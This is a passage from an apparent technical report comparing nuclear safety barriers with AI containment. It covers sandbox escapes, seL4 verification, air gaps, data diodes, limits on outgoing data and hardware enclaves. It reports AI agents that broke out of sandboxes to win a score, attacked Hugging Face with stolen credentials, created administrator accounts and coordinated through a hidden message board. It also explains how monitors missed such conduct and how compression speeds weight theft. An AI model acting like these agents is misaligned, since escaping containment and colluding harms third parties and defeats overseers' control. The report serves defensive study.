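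Monitoring also has limits. Anthropic tried new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this misled the monitors too.

### A defeated wall and an open one

OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, much as lightning can burn through a metal case. In Anthropic's cases, nobody had closed the barrier, which was also the problem in the Pantex building with the missing clamp.

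A sandbox left open by mistake is an easier problem than one that models can break out of. Anthropic could have discovered its mistake before the first run with one attempt to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a properly isolated sandbox would have contained the same models for up to 34 hours, the length of the longest run. It is somewhat encouraging that when Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations in its own sandboxes, it found misconfigurations that models had used, but no case in which a model had broken the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources.

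OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about, so checking the settings would not have been enough to contain them. A test can show definitively whether a connection is open, but a search for unknown flaws can always miss one.

The agents that used the message board in May had permission to read from and write to the store, and OpenAI had given them the shared credentials. They could exchange notes without exploiting any flaw, so the message board fits neither description. By Lampson's analysis, the store was a communication channel because one program could write to it and another could read from it, whatever its designers meant it for.

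### What a sandbox lacks

A warhead's barrier only has to keep energy below a threshold, but harm from an AI agent has no comparable unit. The agents' way into Hugging Face began with 14 user credentials, each a short string of text. Limiting how much data crosses the wall could make a very large file harder to steal, but a limit strict enough to stop a password would also stop almost any useful work.

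Software also has no property like conductivity or melting point that stays the same whoever maintains the barrier. It does have an advantage over metal, because engineers can sometimes prove mathematically what a program allows, as they have for a small kernel called seL4. The barriers in these incidents had no such proof, and their protection depended on versions and settings that people kept changing. OpenAI notes in its report that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap.

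An AI sandbox has many openings, and not all of them are known. The Linux kernel alone accepts more than 300 kinds of request from programs, and a flaw in how it handles any of them may let a program escape. Each shared service adds more openings. During the July cleanup, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories in the package store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

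Finally, a sandbox has no weaklink. An accident destroys a weaklink directly, so no detector is needed, but breaking out of a container does not disable the model. The nearest equivalent is a monitor that ends the run when an agent tries to escape. In Brewer's terms this is an active feature, because it has to detect the attempt and then act, and the Mythos 5 case shows that detection can fail.

Ending the run isn't irreversible either. On 19 July a different OpenAI model, in a separate run, found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping those agents would not have removed the keys.

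### An accident and a search

The best reason to compare the two fields is that both must guard against failures too harmful to learn from by trial and error. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues begin their argument for layered defence with the Goldsboro accident. They list the American approach to preventing accidental nuclear detonation alongside similar methods in aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity. In all these fields, they argue, failure can do great harm, the technology is complex, and it is uncertain what might go wrong. Advanced AI has all three features, so its developers shouldn't rely on any one layer, however robust.

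That advice fits the incidents well. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer, and OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that had already broken through another layer. But Goldsboro is an awkward example, because a single accident defeated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. Sandia responded with a barrier simple enough to analyse, and adding layers to a complex system doesn't make it easier to analyse. Ee and colleagues take most of their detailed advice from cybersecurity, which has long had to deal with adversaries.

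The larger difficulty is that a capable agent, unlike a fire, looks for openings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sandbox has two independent layers and that each attempt on a layer has a one in a thousand chance of success. An accident that strikes each layer once has a one in a million chance of getting through both, because the probabilities multiply. An agent that keeps its progress can try the first layer until it gets through, then start on the second. Each layer takes 1,000 attempts on average, so the expected total is only their sum, 2,000 attempts.

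OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and they could share what they learned on the message board. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs so that the others could learn from the result. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left. Unlike a lightning strike, a failed attempt therefore made the next one more likely to succeed.

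OpenAI argues in its report that with several independent controls, a group of agents must get past all of them "simultaneously". Its own account of 9 July suggests otherwise, since the agent got past the virtual machine first and the network controls afterwards. The argument works only if someone notices and repairs the first break before the agent gets through the second layer. The layers then give people time to respond, which is also the purpose of the delay times in nuclear use control. A sandbox around a capable agent therefore has more in common with use control than with the exclusion region. Delay is useful only if people respond, and in June OpenAI's staff had an alert and let the run continue.

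The agents don't fit neatly into the nuclear distinction between accident and misuse. They acted deliberately, and many wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task before joining it. But they were trying to get a passing score, and METR found no sign in their reasoning about transcripts that they meant to deceive people as well as the scorer. Their motive makes little difference to containment, because a search for a way out tests the sandbox in the same way regardless.

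Motive matters more for prevention, because developers can make an agent less likely to look for a way out, which nobody can do with a fire. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers' models use. Removing impossible tasks should help too. But the sandbox is there for when training and instructions fail, so a developer who relies on the agent's good behaviour has not shown that the sandbox would hold if the agent tried to escape.

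## seL4: software isolation with a machine-checked proof

The sandboxes in the 2026 incidents ran on software that nobody had proved correct. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel. Its developers, at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales, have proved that its code keeps programs apart. The proofs depend on a published list of assumptions, and a computer checks the reasoning. seL4 is the strongest candidate among software barriers for a safety claim like the one made for an exclusion region.

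### Why a small kernel can be proved correct

A kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode and has unlimited access to the hardware. It controls which programs run, what memory they can use and how they communicate. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) point out in *seL4* that any fault in the kernel can therefore undermine the rest of the system.

Mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), who helped create seL4, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that these systems have thousands of faults. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it contains only the functions that need privileged access. File systems, networking and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which gives the processor direct instructions.

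According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length. A kernel with a specification a thousand times as long would take about a million times the effort. Dividing the kernel into separate modules would reduce that figure, but the calculation shows why the team chose such a small kernel.

### Matching the code to its specification

The first proof established functional correctness, meaning that the code does only what its specification allows. The specification describes the effect of every request a program can make but leaves some choices open. For example, the scheduler, which decides what runs next, may pick anything that is ready to run. A second, more detailed description fixes the rule for choosing, and the C code implements that rule.

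One description refines another if it never produces a result that the other rules out. For every starting state s and every sequence of events e, the C code must satisfy:

results of the code from s under e ⊆ results the specification allows from s under e

The team proved that the detailed description refines the specification and that the C code refines the detailed description, so the C code also refines the specification. Because programs running on the kernel may do anything in this model, the theorem covers programs that Klein and colleagues describe as "benign, buggy, or malicious".

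The seL4 team wrote most of the proof by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each logical step. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, on 29 July 2009 they removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for a step that lacks a proof. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into reusable tools and research. A later paper by members of the team puts the total at 25. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years.

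Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple mistakes such as typos, but Klein and colleagues report that these could often crash the kernel or create a security hole.

Changes to the kernel take a lot of work to verify. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year. The team can, however, rerun the proof after a change, and the checker rejects any step that no longer holds. OpenAI had no such check on changes to its sandbox's configuration.

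A proof of functional correctness cannot show that the specification describes what users want. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the code now has precisely the same bugs as the specification. The next two proofs partly address this by showing that the specification has particular security properties.

### Limits on what a program can change

A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a region of memory, only if it holds a capability, which is a token that identifies the object and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores these tokens, and programs cannot forge them.

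*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves two limits on programs. Integrity means a program can change only what it has authority to change. Authority confinement means its authority cannot grow beyond what the system's policy allows. Both hold only for suitable policies. A policy that gives one program complete control over another, for instance, does not separate them.

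One example is a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks with different secrecy levels. The router inside the device, which carries the traffic, is a full copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code that nobody could realistically verify. It doesn't need to be verified, because the kernel limits what the router can change, whatever its code does. A small manager program does need checking, because it can reach both networks. It replaces the router with a fresh copy each time the terminal changes networks.

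The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent, since its developers cannot verify everything it might do either. They would need to verify only the kernel and the few programs with the authority to do something dangerous.

### Two partitions and one permitted channel

Integrity concerns what a program can change, whereas confidentiality concerns what it can learn. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proved that information flows between partitions only as the policy allows. A partition is a group of programs and memory that the kernel keeps separate from the others. The proof assumes that all programs are malicious and cooperate with each other, and that the attacker knows all the system's code.

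In one example, Partition 2 can read one page of Partition 1's memory, and Partition 1 can send signals to Partition 2. Information can flow from Partition 1 to Partition 2 but not back.

Suppose that Partition 2 holds a secret key. Imagine running the system twice, from starting states s and t that differ only in the key. Write s ~₁ t when Partition 1's contents are the same in both states. After any number of steps, n, the theorem gives:

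if s ~₁ t, then sₙ ~₁ tₙ

Nothing in Partition 1 ever depends on the key, so no program there can work it out. The guarantee does not hold in the other direction, because Partition 1 may write any of its data to the shared page.

To prove this, the team had to find every way the kernel might accidentally reveal information. For example, when Partition 1 sends a signal, the kernel checks whether a program in Partition 2 is waiting for it, so the team had to show that the sender sees the same result either way. They also replaced the scheduler with one that gives each partition fixed turns, so that one partition's activity cannot affect which partition runs next.

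The proof also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears. A program that gave up its capability could therefore find out whether another partition still held one, much as Lampson's programs could signal by opening and closing a file. The team solved this by requiring a spare copy of each shared capability in a place that no partition can reach, so the last one never disappears.

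This work took about 51 person-months over 21 months, and the information-flow proof itself has 27,756 lines. The effort was far less than the original proof required, because the team could reason about the specification and then use refinement to extend the result to the code.

### What the proofs assume

The confidentiality theorem applies only after somebody has set up the system correctly. At start-up, one program has complete authority, and it has to create the partitions, hand out the right capabilities and then remove itself. If it gave a partition access to the internet by mistake, the kernel would work as proved and still allow that access. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations failed in a similar way.

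The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the other conditions. The hardware must match the proof's model of it. About 340 lines of Arm assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor, must be absent or well behaved. This last condition matters for AI because the graphics processors that run AI models normally access memory directly. But a sandbox for an agent's commands doesn't need a graphics processor if the model runs on a separate machine.

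The original proof also assumed that the compiler translated C into machine instructions correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a further proof that checks the compiled program against the C code. On processors covered by this proof, users no longer have to trust the compiler.

In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed two failures of these assumptions. On some older Arm processors, a program with enough authority could crash the whole system by having the kernel carry out cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. (A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.) On some Arm systems, a program could also overwrite another program's value in a processor register. Both flaws affected verified versions of seL4, because the proofs assume that cache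 maintenance and switching between programs work correctly. The crash flaw was in every earlier version, including those proved never to crash if the assumptions hold.

The same release fixed a worse flaw in an unverified version of seL4 for 64-bit Intel-type processors. The flaw let a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that managed it, run its own code inside the kernel. The proofs cover only particular configurations, so they may not apply if a developer installs seL4 on other hardware or with other options.

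### Spectre, Meltdown and timing

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the way many processors save time. A processor predicts which instructions it will need next, executes them early and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. But those instructions may already have loaded data into the cache, and a program can detect this because cached data is faster to read.

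Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 255, and 256 memory locations are numbered the same way. The attacker arranges for the discarded instructions to load the location whose number matches the secret, then times a read from each location. If location 82 is much faster to read than the rest, the secret is 82. Meltdown let ordinary programs read kernel memory this way on affected processors. Spectre made other programs leak their own data.

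The hardware model in the seL4 proofs doesn't include a cache or the time a read takes. In that model, discarded instructions have no effect and the theorem about Partition 1 remains true. On a real processor with these flaws, Partition 1 might still learn the key. This could happen even if the proof contains no errors, because its assumption about the machine is false.

Murray and colleagues had stated in 2013 that their proof did not cover timing channels, which leak information through how long operations take. The integrity proof holds even if such channels exist, and Spectre and Meltdown let attackers read data but not change it. Such leaks would still be a serious gap in containing an AI system, since a leaked password could let the system escape.

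*Time Protection* (2018) proposed that operating systems should prevent these leaks, just as they already prevent unauthorised access to memory, and tested a version of seL4 that does so on Arm and Intel-type processors. The basic method is to divide the cache between programs or clear it before another program runs. The clearing must take a fixed time, or its duration could reveal what the previous program did.

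Proving that this works is harder. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof is possible if the processor keeps to a stated contract with the operating system. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) set out the mathematics for connecting such a proof to seL4's existing ones, but noted that nobody had yet proved a system free of timing channels. In March 2026 Heiser said the work was still in progress. Even a finished proof would apply only to processors that keep to the contract.

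### The proofs in 2026, and AI that writes them

By March 2026 the seL4 proofs had grown to well over a million lines. Later that year Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. The company also proved functional correctness on RISC-V, an open processor design, for a version of seL4 that guarantees critical programs enough processor time. So far, all these proofs cover only a single processor core, while servers normally use many. Heiser reports that a proof for several cores is under way.

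AI may reduce the work of writing such proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 theorems that people had already proved. It proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Frontier models are much larger, so the 2026 result probably understates what AI can now do.

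People don't have to trust an AI system to accept its proof, because Isabelle checks it like any other. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a proof search that relies on this checking. A language model suggests steps, other software repairs them, and Isabelle runs each one to find out what remains to be proved. People must still check that the theorem expresses the property they want and that its assumptions are realistic. If an AI system wrote both the specification and the proof, it could produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

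AI is also good at finding flaws in unproved software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its Claude models found in 680 open-source projects. Anthropic also reported some of the issues that the seL4 Foundation fixed in release 17.0.0, although the foundation's announcement doesn't mention whether AI found them. According to the announcement, the release fixed unverified configurations and audited code that the proofs do not cover. The announcement mentions no flaw in the proved code.

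### Proofs and physical tests

A kernel request that carries four 32-bit values has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. The functional correctness theorem covers every one, including any that an attacker would choose. By contrast, tests of a stronglink support a claim only for the conditions the engineers tested.

This difference matters most when the system inside the barrier is looking for a way out. If seL4's assumptions hold, no sequence of requests can break the isolation it enforces, so an agent gains nothing from repeated attempts.

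Physical tests, however, can reveal properties that nobody thought to model, because a fire acts on the whole object. Sandia's engineers learned by burning real circuit boards that charred insulation conducts electricity. A proof based on the circuit diagram would have missed this, just as the seL4 proofs missed the leaks through processor caches.

A proof also does not give the probability that its assumptions are true. An engineer who wanted to claim a one-in-a-million risk for an seL4 barrier would need evidence about the processor, the start-up code and the configuration, and gathering it would raise the usual problems of testing. Attacks on working systems provide some of this evidence. In 2021 the American defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone protected by seL4. Heiser reports that none succeeded, but this is little evidence of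 what a more capable attacker could do.

A proof also does not prevent harm through a channel that the policy permits. If OpenAI had run its agents on a verified seL4 system, they could not have escaped their partition through a flaw in the Linux kernel, provided the proof's assumptions held. They could still have exploited the package store, an ordinary program that the kernel's proofs do not cover. They could also have kept leaving notes for one another there, because the policy would have permitted it.

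## Air gaps, one-way links and limits on outgoing data

A formally verified kernel still carries any traffic its policy permits. An air gap removes the connection, so no data can travel over it, even if the software is flawed. Engineers who need some traffic can use a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, or limit how much data leaves in a given time. These barriers depend more directly on physics than a sandbox does, and the limit on outgoing data is the most like the energy threshold of an exclusion region.

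### How data crosses an air gap

In computing, an air gap is the absence of any wired or wireless network connection between a system and others. A misconfiguration alone left Anthropic's 2026 evaluations open to the internet, but someone has to attach a cable or a radio to connect an air-gapped machine. Computers can still leak small amounts of data across an air gap through heat, sound or radio emissions, so the most sensitive sites also shield their rooms.

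Far more data crosses an air gap because people carry it. An isolated system still needs updates, repairs and new data, and its owners want results from it. Draft guidance on reactor cybersecurity, issued by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2022, lists air-gapped systems under *indirect connections*, along with "sneaker nets", in which people carry data between machines on portable media. According to the guidance, isolation greatly improves security, but infected media and diagnostic equipment can still compromise an isolated system. Someone may also unknowingly install a part with a built-in radio. The guidance therefore recommends that plant operators protect isolated systems as diligently as connected ones.

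The best-known example of malware crossing an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted equipment that had no internet connection and controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The worm could spread on USB drives, so anyone who plugged an infected drive into a computer at the plant could bring it in unknowingly. Published accounts differ on who brought it in. Once inside, it changed the centrifuges' speed while operators saw normal readings. RAND, an American research organisation, notes in a 2024 report on protecting AI models that Stuxnet used at least four zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about.

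The attackers needed those flaws to take over computers, but the worm crossed the air gap by a route that the plant's own staff could use. A perfect barrier makes a warhead useless, and a computer that nobody can update or read is nearly useless too. Warhead designers build an opening into the barrier and test it, but an air gap has no designed opening, so its users create their own with laptops and USB drives.

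An "air-gapped" network can also be less isolated than the term suggests. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an air-gapped network for the most valuable AI models. It would have no connection to outside networks, but it could link buildings in different cities through encrypted cables. Each link would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one supplier's mistake would not expose the traffic. The draft lists as an open question whether such long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state.

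### A link with no way back

A data diode keeps the connection but removes the return path. Many diodes use optical fibre, according to OPSWAT, a cybersecurity vendor. The data crosses in three steps:

1. On the sending side, a light source turns the data into pulses of light.
2. The fibre carries the pulses to the other side.
3. On the receiving side, a sensor turns the pulses back into data.

The sending side has no sensor and the receiving side has no light source, so nothing can travel back along the fibre. This remains true even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends. But the receiver can't confirm that a message arrived or ask for a missing piece, so the sender has to repeat the data or add extra information that lets the receiver repair errors.

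A nuclear plant can install a data diode that lets data flow only outwards. Engineers in an office can then read temperatures and pressures from the control system, but nobody can send a command back through the diode. Under the NRC's 2022 draft guide, plant staff should check security controls, including data diodes, and trace every connection to its end, scanning electronically where they can't follow the cable. Tracing matters because a diode controls only its own fibre, and a second cable would bypass it, much as an unbonded pipe can carry lightning current into a shielded building at Pantex. The guide still supports the cybersecurity rules for large American reactors, according to the NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

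A diode guarantees that data moves in only one direction, but that data can still be harmful. If a plant used one to bring in software updates, an infected update would pass through as easily as a clean one. Thiergart and colleagues address this problem for the outside data that AI developers need for training and testing. Their draft requires a separate staging area, where automated tools screen the data and people review whatever the tools flag. They concede that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers.

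Using diodes with an AI system is harder because a useful system has to receive questions and send answers. An inward diode would keep secrets from leaving but would also block the answers. An outward diode would block the questions, and any answers it let out could carry hidden data. Two diodes in opposite directions restore two-way communication, although each still carries data only one way.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres for running trained models, built with diodes, strict partitions and mathematically verified rules for communication between the partitions. The rules have to limit what messages may contain because the diodes control only their direction. RAND considers the technology ready to build now, but limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make these data centres unsuitable for most purposes. RAND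 recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### The 11.6-day example

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's safeguards. If an AI system copied its own weights to outside computers, the developer could no longer switch it off.

Weights are also very large. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts those of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more. If data can leave a building only at a fixed rate, copying a file that large takes a minimum time:

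minimum time = size of the weights ÷ outgoing rate

For one terabyte of weights and a limit of one megabyte per second, this gives:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Halving the rate at which data can leave the servers doubles the time needed to steal a model's weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that most secrets, such as emails or source code, are too small for upload limits to protect. Model weights are much larger, so a strict enough limit might prevent their theft even after an attacker had taken over every server that runs the model.

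The limit only has to count bytes, whereas a filter that searches messages for stolen data has to recognise the data however it is disguised. The limit also holds up better than a sandbox against a persistent agent, because repeated attempts to send data faster don't increase the capacity of the link. That is true only if the agent can't change the limit, so Thiergart and colleagues specify hardware that enforces it.

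### Limits in practice since 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the computing environments that hold its model weights. The company introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as part of more than 100 new security controls, and called them more experimental than the others. It expected to lower the limits until an attacker would find it very hard to copy the weights unnoticed. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It said it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks.

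Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, corporate spies and similar groups, not a government that targeted the company specifically. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft with that stronger attacker in mind. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They worked with security staff from AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft's title refers to the highest of five security levels that RAND defined in 2024.

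Under the draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", which are separate networks that each occupy a single building and are different from the hardware enclaves inside processors. A hardware limit on outgoing data should make copying the weights impractically slow, even if nobody notices the attempt. Staff who need to move more data must carry it on encrypted drives. The draft doesn't set the limit, because it depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. Official guidance is also at an early stage. In July 2026 the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which analyses the threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations.

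A large public service is hard to run under a low limit on outgoing data. A limit of one megabyte per second allows 86.4 gigabytes out per day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies running AI models often need to move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. If a service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, an attacker who could use all of that capacity could copy out one terabyte of weights in a day.

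Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would plausibly have produced each answer. In their tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data, so a transfer that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. But the check again requires examining content. It also assumes that the attacker has tampered with the server, so it would not stop a model that revealed its own weights as part of its normal behaviour.

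Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by concentrating on models that a company uses for its own research. Such a model can do most of its work inside the enclave and send out only results. In their draft, they suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside can carry out. Their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. Otherwise, they call for other controls.

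### What weakens the limit

The calculation uses the size of the file that leaves, which may be much smaller than the original weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a sixteenth of its size. After some retraining, it performed almost as well as before. They estimate that a hundredfold reduction may be possible, and found signs that larger models compress better. A sixteenfold reduction would change the times for one terabyte as follows:

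| Outgoing limit | Uncompressed | Compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | 1.2 days | 1.7 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 17 hours |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 7.2 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 72 days |

A developer should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest useful version of the model, with a margin for future improvements in compression. Engineers leave a similar margin below a detonator's threshold, but better algorithms don't lower that threshold.

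A thief may not need the weights. Research methods that make training more efficient can be worth years of progress to a competitor, according to RAND, and they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A limit on outgoing data also has to cover every route the weights could take. It has to apply to the combined rate of all servers, because thousands of them could each send a small share of the weights. A person with a portable drive could avoid the network entirely.

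The limit mainly buys time, so its value depends on what happens in that time. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which defenders have the same chance, p, of detecting the theft each day. The probability that a theft lasting T days succeeds is then:

(1 − p)ᵀ

Suppose p is 10%, an invented figure. A theft that takes 11.6 days then succeeds about 29% of the time, and compressing the data so that it takes 17 hours raises that to 93%. At a tenth of the data rate, the uncompressed theft takes 116 days and succeeds only about five times in a million. That probability is similar to a nuclear safety figure, but it depends on the assumption that each day's chance is independent of the others. If a design flaw makes a monitor miss the leak on the first day, it may miss it on all 116 days, and the theft would succeed.

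A very slow leak may also be harmless because, as Rinberg and colleagues note, the stolen model may no longer be valuable after months or years. Ageing resembles a weaklink in that respect, but an outdated model still works. It may be worth little to a competitor and still be dangerous if a criminal obtains it.

### Whether information has a harm threshold

Limits on outgoing data can protect the weights, but they don't make an AI system's output safe in general. Energy below a detonator's threshold is safe whatever its source. The harm a message does depends on what it says and who acts on it, so a command of a few bytes that opens a valve can do more harm than a terabyte of random numbers. A link that needs 11.6 days to carry the weights can carry a 20-byte password in 20 microseconds.

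Lowering the limit on outgoing data leaves the system fewer messages to choose from, but the most harmful one can still be among them. With n bits, a system can send any of 2ⁿ messages. Ten bits allow 1,024, and if these include an order to release a toxic chemical, sending it takes no more bits than sending any other message. Even one bit can do harm if an operator has agreed to act on a "yes". Only a limit of zero bits would rule out harm through the link, but an AI system that can send nothing out is useless.

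Very short answers have the advantage that people can examine every possible one in advance. If a system may reply only "yes" or "no", its operators can decide beforehand how they will act on each answer, and not ask the question if either outcome would be dangerous. They could perhaps do the same for the 1,024 answers that 10 bits allow, but not for the roughly 10³⁰ that 100 bits allow. Babcock and colleagues suggested a similar limit for the strictest kind of containment, with messages too simple for a system to manipulate people. They proposed studying how much information could pass safely under such rules.

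This scheme's safety comes from knowing what each answer will cause, and the small number of bits only makes the checking manageable. The scheme also weakens with use, since a hundred yes-or-no answers together carry 100 bits. Even one false "yes" can do harm, for example if the question was whether a drug is safe. Most people also want a system that can write a program or explain its reasoning, which takes more than a few bits. Babcock and colleagues warned that if a container is too inconvenient, researchers may break something essential to its security to get their work done.

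The best reply to the objection is that some harms do require a large amount of data. Copying the weights is the clearest case, and it is important because a developer can't shut down or correct a copy running on somebody else's computers. A developer can make a claim similar to the one for an exclusion region, that nobody can take a usable copy out over the network in less than a stated time. To defend this claim, the developer has to know the size of the smallest usable copy, cap every outgoing link and show that staff would detect and stop a theft within that time. Engineers can measure a link's capacity directly, but they can only estimate the size of the smallest usable copy from the compression methods known so far.

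This claim covers only theft of the weights, but an AI system can do serious damage without moving them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, their own weights stayed where they were, and a link of one megabyte per second could easily have carried most of what they sent.

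## Hardware enclaves for AI models

A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights over a network, but someone with access to the machine could still copy them from memory to a drive. A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a processor feature meant to prevent this. It encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

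Companies have long encrypted data on disks and in transit. But Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that this protection disappears when a model processes a prompt, because the prompt then sits in memory as readable text. The model's weights are also unencrypted in memory while it runs.

### How an enclave works

A hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can also run a *confidential* virtual machine, which the hypervisor can start and stop but not read. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list three properties that such a machine provides:

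- **Confidentiality:** the processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold.
- **Integrity:** the hardware detects changes to that memory, including the replacement of new data with an old copy.
- **Attestation:** the hardware signs a statement of the software it loaded, which somebody elsewhere can check.

The processor keeps the encryption keys in protected registers that no software can read. It encrypts data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so the hypervisor can read the data only in encrypted form. The hypervisor can still detect which parts of memory the program uses, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), a MIRI fellowship project.

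Attestation is necessary because a remote customer can't see what software is running. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer has certified, and the customer compares them with the expected values.

A matching fingerprint shows that the expected software started, but not that the software is safe. The fingerprint may also be incomplete. According to an audit of a private AI service for WhatsApp, cited by Gloria Z, settings missing from the fingerprint could change what the software does without changing the result of the check.

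### One request, from attestation to reply

AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. Suppose a hospital wants to send a patient's record to a model that runs on a cloud company's machine. *Confidential Inference Systems*, published by Pattern Labs and Anthropic (2025), and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the main steps:

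1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive the same secret over a line that others can read.
3. The processor and the GPU produce signed reports, and a verification service compares them with reference values.
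4. The model owner's key service checks the evidence and sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it. The enclave decrypts the weights.
5. The hospital's software checks the attestation and encrypts the record with a public key that the attestation contains.
6. The enclave decrypts the record and encrypts it again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts it and runs the model.
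7. The answer returns by the same route, and the enclave encrypts it for the hospital before sending it out.

The first four steps normally happen only at start-up. On its way to the GPU, the data passes in encrypted form through memory that anyone on the machine can read. Each message carries a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends also count the messages, so the receiver rejects any old one that someone resends.

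According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 did not encrypt its own memory or its links to other GPUs, but the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

The protection also causes a fairly small loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that it slowed well-configured Blackwell GPUs by about 1–3% when running models, and poorly configured ones by 30–40%. It slowed training on eight GPUs by 10–13%. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, although its own results show losses of 1% to 7.5%. Asad and Grunseid state that they did not examine whether the protection holds against an attacker.

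Companies already sell such services. In September 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere added encryption of this kind to its Model Vault service. Cohere's *Security Model* says the aim is to prevent Cohere, the model's provider and the owner of the computers from reading a customer's prompts or the replies.

### Which way the wall faces

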